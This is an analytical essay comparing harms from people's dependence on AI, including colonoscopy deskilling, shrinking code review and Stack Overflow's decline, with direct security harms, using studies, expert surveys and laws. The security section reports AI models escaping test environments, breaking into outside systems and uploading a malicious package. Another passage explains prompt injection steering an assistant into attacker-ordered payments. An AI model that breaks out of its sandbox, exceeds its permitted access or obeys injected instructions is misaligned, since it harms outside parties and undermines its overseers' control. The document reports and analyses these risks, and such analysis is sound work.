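Chat logs can't show how well people do their jobs when the AI is off, but some workplace records can. Endoscopy clinics are the best example so far. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the patient's bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Clinics track the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher detection rates are associated with fewer cancers later, so a drop in the rate matters to patients.

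### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021. The software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. The clinics randomly switched it on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work in the three months before AI was introduced with their unaided work in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

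| Examinations | Number | Found an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points, and the margin of error puts the drop between 1.6 and 10.5 points. Detection fell in all four clinics, and adjusting for patients' age and sex did not shrink the effect.

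If AI caused the drop, "inattention" may describe it better than "deskilling". Doctors with decades of practice are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for the software's marker might keep waiting for it when the AI is off. Such inattention could wear off much faster than a lost skill would return.

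Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors were probably busier and may have seen a different mix of patients. The researchers did not know the reason for the examination in 37% of cases, which limits how well they could adjust for differences between patients. The clinic with the highest detection rate in the first period, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points, as expected if its earlier rate was partly luck.

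The detection rate with AI on is hard to explain by deskilling alone. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which pooled 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients, found that the software used in Poland raised detection by 26%. If nothing else had changed, the Polish doctors should have reached about 36% with AI on. They reached 25.3%, which is lower than their earlier rate without AI, though that gap could be chance. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, which would also account for some of the fall with AI off. That seems likelier than the doctors having become so inattentive that the software couldn't make up for it.

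In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may redirect the attention that AI frees up to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They see no harm in this as long as hospitals keep doctors able to work without AI, for example by scheduling periods with the software off, much as airlines make pilots fly by hand. The policy is sensible, but the study did not measure whether the Polish doctors had got better at anything else. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, and called for proper trials.

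### A trial in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, though without randomisation. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which doesn't require a laboratory.

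| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it, and neither group did significantly worse after it was removed. The trial was large enough to rule out a fall as big as the Polish one among the experienced doctors, but not a fall of four or five points.

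Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still working with AI on some days and without it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear after exposure ends, as a lapse of attention would. They also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, though growing experience could hide a loss over that long a period.

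The same problem affects the Norwegian results for less experienced doctors, who had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase than in the first. They might have improved further if they had never used AI. Three of the seven doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Larger trials of beginners don't show whether AI limited their improvement. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, every trial it pooled measured detection with AI on, and none tested the doctors without it afterwards.

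If the whole Polish fall was real and due to AI, using AI would only bring doctors back to almost exactly where they started, since raising 22.4% by 26% gives 28.2%. Patients would gain nothing on days with AI and lose on days without it. Budzyń and colleagues also worry that unaided doctors in the randomised trials were doing worse than they used to, which would make AI look better than it is. If the Norwegian trial is the better guide, AI helps less experienced doctors without visible harm and makes little difference to experienced ones.

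The benefit to patients is uncertain in either case. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that many of the extra adenomas are tiny and that no randomised trial has yet shown fewer cancers or deaths. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a trial of 1,356 people in Taiwan, found a significant gain only in one exploratory subgroup. Detection in the trial's setting was already high without AI.

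### Who still reads the code

Software companies' records show whether people check the AI's work. Programmers submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague traditionally reads before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The researchers estimate that developers' own use of AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level, but they can't say how much of the remaining increase was due to AI.

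The number of reviewers did not keep up. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review by AI went from 19% to 84%. The total number of pull requests had roughly tripled, because the company also had more developers. For every 100 pull requests it handled in early 2025, it handled about 310 in April 2026, which divide up roughly like this:

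| What human reviewers did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commented | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |

People were commenting on more changes than before, so they had not stopped checking. But about nine times as many changes were going in without a colleague's review. Nobody can tell from the records whether the people who submitted these changes, or reviewers who approved changes without commenting, read them carefully.

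The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, which suggests that mistakes did not surge. Changes that the company labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same person, and they drew slightly more comments.

This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but much weaker evidence that quality held up, because developers reverse a change only if somebody notices the problem and undoing the change is the easiest fix. He and colleagues point out that counting reversals misses outages and hard-to-maintain code. Developers also submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, while their total output rose only 1.8 times in the same analysis. They may have been using the time AI saved them to clear old bugs, or fixing new ones that AI had introduced.

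Reversals are also a poor measure of whether people still understand the product. Code review is one of the ways programmers learn what their colleagues have built. An engineer who approves forty changes without comment may be unable to explain any of them, and she will need to understand them if the AI reviewer misses a flaw.

It isn't clear that AI code review is freeing people to read the difficult parts properly. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which developers who had adopted AI review did not find it any easier to keep up with the volume of code.

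Some people who build AI say they have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also found that people wrote fewer review comments per line of code in leading open-source AI projects as output grew. Comments per line could fall simply because AI writes longer code, so this is suggestive at best.

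Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which an independent examiner picks an important piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI. If they can't, development of that work would stop until they can. The audits would test understanding directly, and examining only a sample would limit the effort required, but someone would still have to decide how much understanding is enough.

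### The decline of Stack Overflow

Programmers also used to solve problems together in public, especially on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) found that activity there fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites within six months of ChatGPT's release. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) notes that the fall was largest for the most widely used programming languages.

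The comparison sites are evidence that the timing was not a coincidence. They included Stack Overflow's Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then a poor substitute for a human answer. If people had simply been tiring of such forums, activity on the comparison sites should have fallen by about as much. The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. An earlier version of the study, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), estimated it at 15.6%.

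Stack Overflow's decline began around 2014, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead*. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) estimate that by November 2025 the number of questions was about 80% lower than the declining trend before ChatGPT would have predicted. In July 2026 users asked 1,442 questions, 99.3% fewer than at the peak in March 2014, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). AI probably isn't directly responsible for the whole drop, because once the people who answer questions start leaving a forum, others have less reason to stay.

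How much this matters depends on which questions disappeared. Han and colleagues sorted a sample of Python questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. They conclude that AI is eroding easy knowledge first while more complex knowledge persists.

However, the number of advanced questions can fall even as their share rises. Of every 100 questions expected without ChatGPT, about 15 would have been advanced. If only 20 questions remained, and 54% of those were advanced, that leaves about 11 advanced questions. By this rough estimate, programmers were also asking over a quarter fewer advanced questions, and the site has shrunk a good deal further since.

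Early evidence was more hopeful. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study of questions up to 2023. After ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while questions combining topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. Perhaps people were using the time they saved to tackle newer problems. But by July 2026 the whole site was receiving fewer questions a month than that increase.

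Losing easy questions does little harm where good answers already exist, since the old pages are still there. New tools are a bigger concern. An AI model can draw on a new tool's manual and often its source code, but it may miss a fault that occurs only on certain machines unless somebody has described it in public.

### Whether the discussion moved elsewhere

Kallel and El Louadi object that programmers may be doing the same reasoning in private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't count it. They are right that no figure from a single site can settle this. Where the discussion went also matters, because others can find answers on another public forum but not in private chats.

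Han and colleagues note that Reddit, a general discussion site, has not seen a comparable decline. People evidently still talk online, but this doesn't show that the missing programming answers are on Reddit. *Coding Alone?*, a study of the code-sharing site GitHub, found that individual programmers' output had become less closely tied to how much they took part in public exchanges there, such as comments and reviews. GitHub is an obvious place for programmers to talk, so this is some evidence against the idea that they just moved their discussions, though they may be using other channels.

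Private chats could still add to shared knowledge if AI companies train on them. One programmer's fix might then reach another through the next model. But the second programmer couldn't see who had found the fix or read other people's objections to it, and the company would decide who could use the model.

Wikipedia has held up far better than Stack Overflow. Han and colleagues cite research in which growth in its views and edits stagnated, especially for content that AI can readily supply. A likely reason for the difference is that Wikipedia's editors mostly write for others, a motive that chatbots don't remove, whereas people ask programming questions because they need an answer, which a chatbot can now give them. This fits the economic model of knowledge collapse, in which shared knowledge is a by-product of solving one's own problems. However, fewer readers could eventually mean fewer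 editors.

### Whether AI makes people's work more alike

People could also keep contributing as much as before while their contributions become more alike. The chatbot users in Melumad and Yun's experiments wrote less distinctive advice, but evidence from everyday writing is less direct. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite studies from 2024 to 2026 showing that words typical of language models have spread through academic writing and even into podcasts. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* cites a 2025 estimate that AI had written all or part of about 9% of US news articles.

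These measurements show how far AI's influence reaches, but not that ideas or research topics are converging. Two researchers could pick up the same vocabulary and still disagree. A test for convergence would have to compare the range of topics that researchers choose with and without AI, and account for some fields adopting it sooner than others.

When people rely on the same AI, their collective decisions can get worse even if each person becomes more accurate. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point to work by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan on "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Suppose nine members of a grants panel each judge proposals correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote will be right 90% of the time. If they all adopt the verdict of one AI that is right 80% of the time, each member becomes more accurate,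 but the panel's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%.

Real panel members share training and prejudices, so their mistakes are never fully independent and the loss would be smaller than this. If the AI were right 95% of the time, there would be no loss. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno also point out that AI may increase variety by giving people access to expertise they never had. The worry about sameness is reasonable, but there is still little evidence for it outside experiments.

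### Proofs without understanding

AI's contribution to public knowledge is clearest in mathematics. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. By late that month, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). These contributions could range from tidying up a step to producing the whole proof.

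In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They see solving problems as only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

The history of mathematics supports them. Nineteenth-century mathematicians who failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem developed ideas about numbers that were more useful than the theorem. As long as people had to understand something new to solve a famous problem, a solution was good evidence of new understanding, but it is weaker evidence when a machine finds the proof.

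On the opposing view, a proof adds to human knowledge whoever finds it, and understanding can come later. In October 2026, an AI from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic puzzles. Many other results had assumed the conjecture was true, and without the refutation people might have kept building on that mistake for decades. Within days, researchers had posted simpler proofs (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). The same month, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published their simplified and strengthened version of a proof produced by an Anthropic model.

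In these cases, AI gave experts something new to understand, and they quickly began studying it. This answers the strongest version of the complaint about AI proofs, that they leave people knowing only that a theorem is true. But many experts badly wanted to understand these results, and those experts had trained on problems that AI had not yet solved. A long proof of a minor theorem would be a harder test, because nobody has much reason to simplify it.

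## How the risk compares with direct security harms

Direct security harms are easier to document than the harms of epistemic dependence, but not necessarily worse. They usually have a date, and often a victim who can describe what happened. Epistemic dependence can be harmful without doing damage on any particular day, as when nobody bothers to understand a theorem or a programming forum shrinks over ten years.

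### What the security record contains

In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Axios, *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, 2026). Over the next few weeks, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also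 entered real companies' systems during tests.

These incidents show that a capable model can break into real systems when nobody intends it to. They are weaker evidence of how much damage such a break-in would do, because the models were working through an exercise.

Criminals do intend damage. In an August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described one who had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data and demanded ransoms, sometimes of more than $500,000. Anthropic had records of the criminal's sessions, so it could describe the attack stage by stage.

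Attackers can also target beliefs. Days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, AI-generated phone calls in Joe Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 voters and urged them to save their vote for November. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* notes that the calls appeared to come from a local political official's number. Anyone who stayed home because of the call acted on a false belief that AI helped create. But somebody planned the calls, and election officials could warn people about them, so they count as a direct security harm.

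There is no such record for the harm that many people fear most, a pandemic started with AI's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of one step towards it, in which 153 novices attempted a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed the tasks. A trial of that size could miss a modest benefit, models have improved a good deal since mid-2025, and the trial can't show what AI would do for a trained biologist. But if the learning trials are too small and too dated to support fears about AI's effects on thinking, fears about novices and bioweapons call for about as much caution.

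### Six measures side by side

| | Direct security harm | Epistemic dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes to months | Months to decades |
| Worst case | Millions of deaths, for example from an engineered disease | A society that can no longer notice and correct its own mistakes |
| Visibility | Usually an event, though some intruders stay hidden | No event, and users are often satisfied |
| Who is responsible | An attacker, or the company whose AI broke in | Users, employers, schools and developers, each in part |
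| Reversibility | Computers can recover, but the dead can't | People can relearn skills while somebody can still teach them |
| Strength of evidence | Strong for break-ins and theft, weak for mass deaths | Fairly strong for short-term learning losses, weak for lasting harm to society |

The last row affects how to read the others, because on both sides the good evidence concerns limited harms, such as a stolen database or a mathematics exam score of 27% instead of 32%, while the worst cases rest on argument. It is therefore unfair to compare a documented harm on one side with a hypothetical harm on the other, such as a break-in with a collapse of public reasoning, or a few lost exam marks with a pandemic.

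Responsibility is clearer for direct security harms than for epistemic dependence, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. In December 2026 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission can question those two companies, but nobody could open an investigation into why millions of people check less than they used to. Still, some slow harms can be traced to one person's decision. At the software company where far more code now goes in without human review, the technology chief had ordered developers to double their output. If the unreviewed code causes trouble in 2030, people there will know to look at that order.

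Whether harm can be reversed depends more on the case than on the type of harm. A hospital with good backups can be running again within weeks of an attack, but nobody can take back patient records that a criminal has published. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists did not do significantly worse after they stopped using AI, so some dependence may do no lasting harm. The harm would be harder to reverse if a profession stopped training people to work without AI and everyone who could do so retired, because the profession would have to rebuild the training as well as the skill.

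### How 272 experts rated the risks

Few studies have put the two kinds of harm on one scale. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did so in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, using a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The researchers recruited 272 experts on AI risk from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

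The study covered 24 risks, and experts rated the severity only of those they claimed to know about. For weapons and cyberattacks, 84 people claimed expertise, and for overreliance 111 did. They considered what could happen by 2030 if governments and organisations took no further precautions specific to AI. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm. The scale covered ten areas of harm, three of which appear here:

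| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of democratic institutions |
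| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Global democratic collapse |

A risk's severity score is the average harm level, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), weighted by the points an expert gives each level. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert puts 20 points on negligible harm, 30 on minor, 30 on substantial, 15 on severe and 5 on catastrophic, which gives a score of 2.55.

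Weapons and cyberattacks tied with two other risks for the highest score, 3.49. The experts gave them a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 (margin of error about 15% to 28%), which fell to 12% if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. Overreliance ranked 20th out of 24 risks. The study's table of exact scores covers only the five most severe risks, but experts gave every risk, including overreliance, more than a 5% chance of catastrophe.

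The researchers also asked everyone, whether or not they claimed expertise, to pick the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks again came first, chosen by 26.8%, and overreliance rose to eighth.

Losses of $100 billion count as a catastrophe even if nobody dies, so Axios was too dramatic when it reported that the experts saw a 20% chance of AI becoming dangerous as a weapon or doing harm on a scale that might kill millions of people. Some experts seem to have had financial losses in mind. One wrote that cyberattacks already cause "more economic damage per year than the catastrophic rating". Part of the 21% could therefore reflect ordinary crime continuing to grow more expensive over the next five years.

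### Whether the scoring favoured sudden harms

The ten areas of harm don't include knowledge, skill or understanding. An inability to tell what is true is mentioned, but as an example of a catastrophe caused by toxic or malicious content. If overreliance left people worse at their jobs and slower to notice mistakes, an expert could count that damage only by converting it into deaths, financial losses or broken institutions.

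Small losses spread over many people could easily reach the catastrophic level. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, so $100 billion over five years comes to roughly $17 per user per year. A few bad purchases or an hour of botched work would cost that much. But an expert would have to think to add up these losses, and the scale's description of that level as "economic collapse" makes that less likely. Others have already added up the losses from cybercrime. The researchers originally set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion and raised it because estimates put some existing damage above that. There is no comparable annual estimate for lost skill.

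The instructions may also have skewed the ratings. According to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, if experts thought a risk could cause several types of harm, they were told to rate it by the most severe one. A cyberattack that could black out a continent would therefore be rated on the severity of the blackout, while a risk that did moderate damage in all ten areas would be rated moderate despite its breadth. Saeri and colleagues warn that their thresholds may be easier to picture for security harms than for gradual social change.

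The five-year horizon also matters because some effects of overreliance would take longer to appear. A child who started school in autumn 2025 will be about ten when it ends, too young for any employer to have seen what she can do without AI. But the horizon can't explain why overreliance ranked so much higher among people's top concerns, because that question also covered 2025 to 2030. Either the experts had worries that the scale left out, or people who knew less about overreliance worried about it more. Saeri and colleagues mention both explanations but can't choose between them.

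The scoring put sudden harms at a disadvantage in one respect, because each additional point represents roughly a hundredfold increase in financial loss. A risk certain to cost $50 million would score 3. So would a risk with even odds of costing nothing or $1 trillion, though its average cost would be ten thousand times higher. For readers concerned mainly with the worst outcomes, the chances of catastrophe are more useful than the severity scores.

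The rank of 20th is even harder to interpret because of how the researchers divided up the risks. Their definition of overreliance includes emotional attachment to chatbots and misuse in medical emergencies, but not people becoming "cognitively enfeebled", which comes under loss of human agency. False information is a separate risk that ranked fifth, with a score of 3.44 and a 12.8% chance of catastrophe. The loss of a shared sense of reality is also listed separately, and 21.6% of experts chose it as a top concern. The security harms are spread over several entries too, so combining the entries on each side might not change which ranks higher. But the rank of overreliance alone leaves out much of the harm to knowledge and belief.

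The ranks also make small differences look large, since only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. The probabilities are probably all too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. All 24 risks, however different, got at least 5% for catastrophe, which is suspicious. Respondents had 100 points to divide among five boxes and may simply have put a few in each.

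The study is reasonable evidence that specialists expect weapons and cyberattacks to cause worse disasters before 2030 than overreliance will, but poor evidence about which will have done more harm by 2050.

### The case for putting security first

OpenAI comes close to a security-first position in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests new models for. Under the April 2025 version, the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, but no longer tracks persuasion, which the previous version included.

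The reasoning behind such a rule is that a society can survive a slow mistake and correct it later, but may not be able to recover from a pandemic. Security measures also tend to have a clear target. A company can withhold a dangerous model, and an engineer can fix the vulnerability that an intruder used, but no one quite knows how to respond when a hundred million people have stopped reading the sources.

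Slow harm leaves time to respond, but fixing it later depends on someone noticing it, and slow harm gives no signal that a response is needed. One of the Delphi experts wrote that overreliance "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing" and is very hard to reverse once institutions have built it in. Another thought that people would neglect the loss of human agency over the next five years, even though those years might offer the only real chance to prevent the worst of it. If that is right, a risk should be judged by how much people can still change before 2030 rather than by the damage it will do before then.

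Aviation partly supports the security-first side. Regulators noticed that automation was eroding pilots' manual skills, and they were urging airlines to have pilots fly by hand months before the crash at San Francisco. But pilots already spent time in simulators, where examiners could see them struggle. Voters and office workers have no comparable tests, so the example supports waiting only in fields where somebody regularly tests people without their tools.

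### The case for putting slow erosion first

Yang and colleagues argue that humanity's ability to deal with any risk may depend on how well its institutions can still form accurate beliefs, and that it may be critical to act before that ability declines. To stop a pandemic, for example, officials have to recognise the outbreak, agree on its cause and persuade people to act. If they do each of these a little worse, every pandemic becomes more dangerous, including those that have nothing to do with AI.

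Jan Kulveit and colleagues reach a related conclusion with a different argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). As Saeri and colleagues summarise it, economies, states and cultures have always needed people's labour, thinking and consent. That need gives ordinary people power, because they can strike, shop elsewhere or vote a government out. As AI replaces what people contribute, those threats lose their force. This can happen simply because each company or ministry keeps choosing the cheaper or better option, without any attack or any AI seeking power.

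In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, one of Yang's co-authors, distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe comes from one overwhelming event, such as a hostile superintelligent AI taking control. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms, including manipulation, insecurity and lost trust, weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. People might underrate these smaller harms partly because historians would probably blame the collapse on the shock.

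These arguments identify a real possibility, but whether it should take priority depends on how much public reasoning erodes. Suppose a society faces five unrelated dangers, each with a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe. Its chance of suffering at least one catastrophe is 9.6%. If worse public reasoning raised each danger's chance by a tenth, to 2.2%, the total would rise to 10.5%. Preventing that increase would reduce the total risk by about as much as halving one of the five dangers. If worse reasoning doubled each chance, the total would reach 18.5%, and preventing that increase would reduce the risk by nearly ten times as much.

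Nobody has measured whether the real figure is closer to a tenth or a doubling, or whether public reasoning is getting worse at all. AI could also improve it, as Yang and colleagues accept. Bad schools, corruption and a collapsing press also weaken our ability to handle everything else, and people don't usually conclude that each should come before every other problem.

Kulveit's argument is mainly about bargaining power, so it also gives less support to worries about epistemic dependence than people sometimes suppose. Workers could understand the economy perfectly and still have no leverage over an employer who no longer needs them, so teaching people to check AI's answers wouldn't restore that leverage.

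### The case against ranking them

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* treats safer models and stronger institutions as complements. Engineers can make a model safe only if an institution can decide what "safe" means and hold the developer to it. The paper gives an example of how AI could undermine that ability without any attack or falsehood. Government agencies that invite public comments tend to treat a well-argued letter as a sign that its author knows and cares about the issue. Once everyone can use AI to write such letters, officials can no longer tell which authors do, even if every letter is honest and comes from a real person. An agency consulting on rules for AI security could therefore misjudge what the public wants.

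The two harms also combine on a much smaller scale. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, discuss prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI will read. Many AI systems can't reliably distinguish such text from their user's instructions, so they may obey it. One defence is to have a person confirm any important action. But suppose an office manager has approved 400 of her AI assistant's payments and never found one wrong. She may well approve the 401st without reading it, in which case her confirmation wouldn't stop a payment that an attacker had instructed the AI to make.

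Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for the gap between how much people rely on AI and how much they have reason to rely on it. They expect this gap to grow during long runs of good results and to become visible only when something serious goes wrong. This is plausible and fits the experiments in which people followed planted errors, but their illustrative curve is not based on measurements.

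Dependence can also make an attack more damaging. For example, criminals might disable the software that helps doctors find growths in the bowel. If the Polish study's finding on deskilling holds, those doctors would then find growths in 22 of every 100 patients, down from 28 before they started using AI. The attack would do less harm at a hospital that had kept its doctors in practice without the software.

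This is a good argument against treating the two risks as rivals, but it doesn't settle how to spend a limited budget. A ministry that can fund only one programme still has to choose between, say, screening orders for synthetic DNA to help stop a virus and paying for school exams without AI to protect students' reasoning. Neither programme does anything about the other problem. Even if the two problems make each other worse, the next million pounds could do much more good if spent on one than on the other.

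The no-ranking view is most useful for finding measures that reduce both risks. For example, engineers could read and explain a sample of AI-written code, which could expose a hidden flaw and would keep them able to find others. For high-stakes decisions, Kasneci and Kasneci suggest requiring the person responsible to write down the justification in her own words. This would slow the office manager down, but only for payments large enough to attract theft.

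### What laws and company tests measure

Current laws mostly cover direct security harms, and some define risk in a way that excludes gradual harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A gradual loss of skill could cause far more damage and still not qualify, because it would not come from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. That deadline makes sense for a break-in, but slow harm has no specific moment when the 72 hours would begin.

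The European Union's AI Act goes somewhat further. It prohibits AI that uses manipulative techniques to cause people significant harm. For high-risk uses, such as some medical devices, it also provides that the people overseeing a system should stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. This addresses overreliance in individual decisions but not deskilling, since a radiologist can be alert to the software's mistakes this year and still gradually lose the practice she needs to spot them.

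*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* makes a similar criticism of the Act, of the risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, and of the Council of Europe's AI treaty. It argues that all three deal mainly with harms to individuals and with particular uses, and have few ways of assessing the combined effect of millions of acceptable uses. The criticism is fair, but it is hard to say what a better law would require, because a regulator can order a company to keep logs or explain a decision but can't easily make people stay curious.

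Company tests follow much the same pattern. OpenAI's list of tracked risks excludes harms that develop slowly and can be fixed later. Anthropic sets two thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, and its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, treats that model as having reached the lower one. Companies do examine some epistemic harms. Anthropic tests its models for flattery, and its researchers took part in the study that rated 1.5 million conversations for disempowerment potential. But these efforts assess what the model writes and, at most, how the user replies, rather than how well the user can work without the model.

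Kasneci and Kasneci argue that overreliance should be treated as a safety problem rather than an interface design problem, and that tests of single exchanges miss risks that build up over many sessions. They are right about the gap, which exists partly because of neglect and partly because these risks are harder to test for. A company can find out before release whether a model will help with a cyberattack, because it only needs to test the model. To find out whether the model weakens people's skills, it would have to keep testing people for months after release, and by then it would probably have replaced the model.

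## What evidence would tell the two harms apart

A hospital might miss more cancers in its third year with an AI tool than it did before it had one. Its doctors may have got worse at reading scans, or somebody may have tampered with the software, and the annual figures would look the same in either case.

### What each explanation predicts

If epistemic dependence is causing the damage, people's unaided performance should fall as they use AI more, even if the AI is accurate and nobody attacks it. If the cause is a direct security harm, the damage should follow some event, and doctors should still read scans well without the tool.

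| | Epistemic dependence | Direct security harm |
|---|---|---|
| What comes first | Months or years of use | An intrusion, misuse or a malfunction, such as an AI agent breaking out of a test |
| Unaided performance | Falls as use grows | Stays the same |
| When harm appears | When the AI is absent or wrong | After the event |
| People who never relied on AI | Safe, unless they need someone who did | Attackers can hurt them directly |

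The last row is less clear-cut than it looks. A patient who has never used a chatbot can be harmed because her doctor trusts one. When a criminal uses AI to steal a shop's customer records, the customers are harmed even if nobody at the shop has ever used AI. It helps to ask whether anyone between the AI and the victim could have caught the fault.

Researchers also have to compare people's work without AI to their work before they had it, or they can easily mistake a useful tool for a harmful one. Suppose a translator did 10 pages a day before she had AI and does 16 with it. If she does 10 on a day without it, she has lost only the tool's help, but if she does 8, she has probably lost some skill. Both are large drops from 16, so comparing them only with her AI-assisted work could make either look like lost skill.

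### When both causes act at once

The two explanations can both be true of the same hospital. These numbers are invented:

| Missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients | Sound AI | Tampered AI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in practice | 20 | 35 |
| Dependent staff | 24 | 95 |

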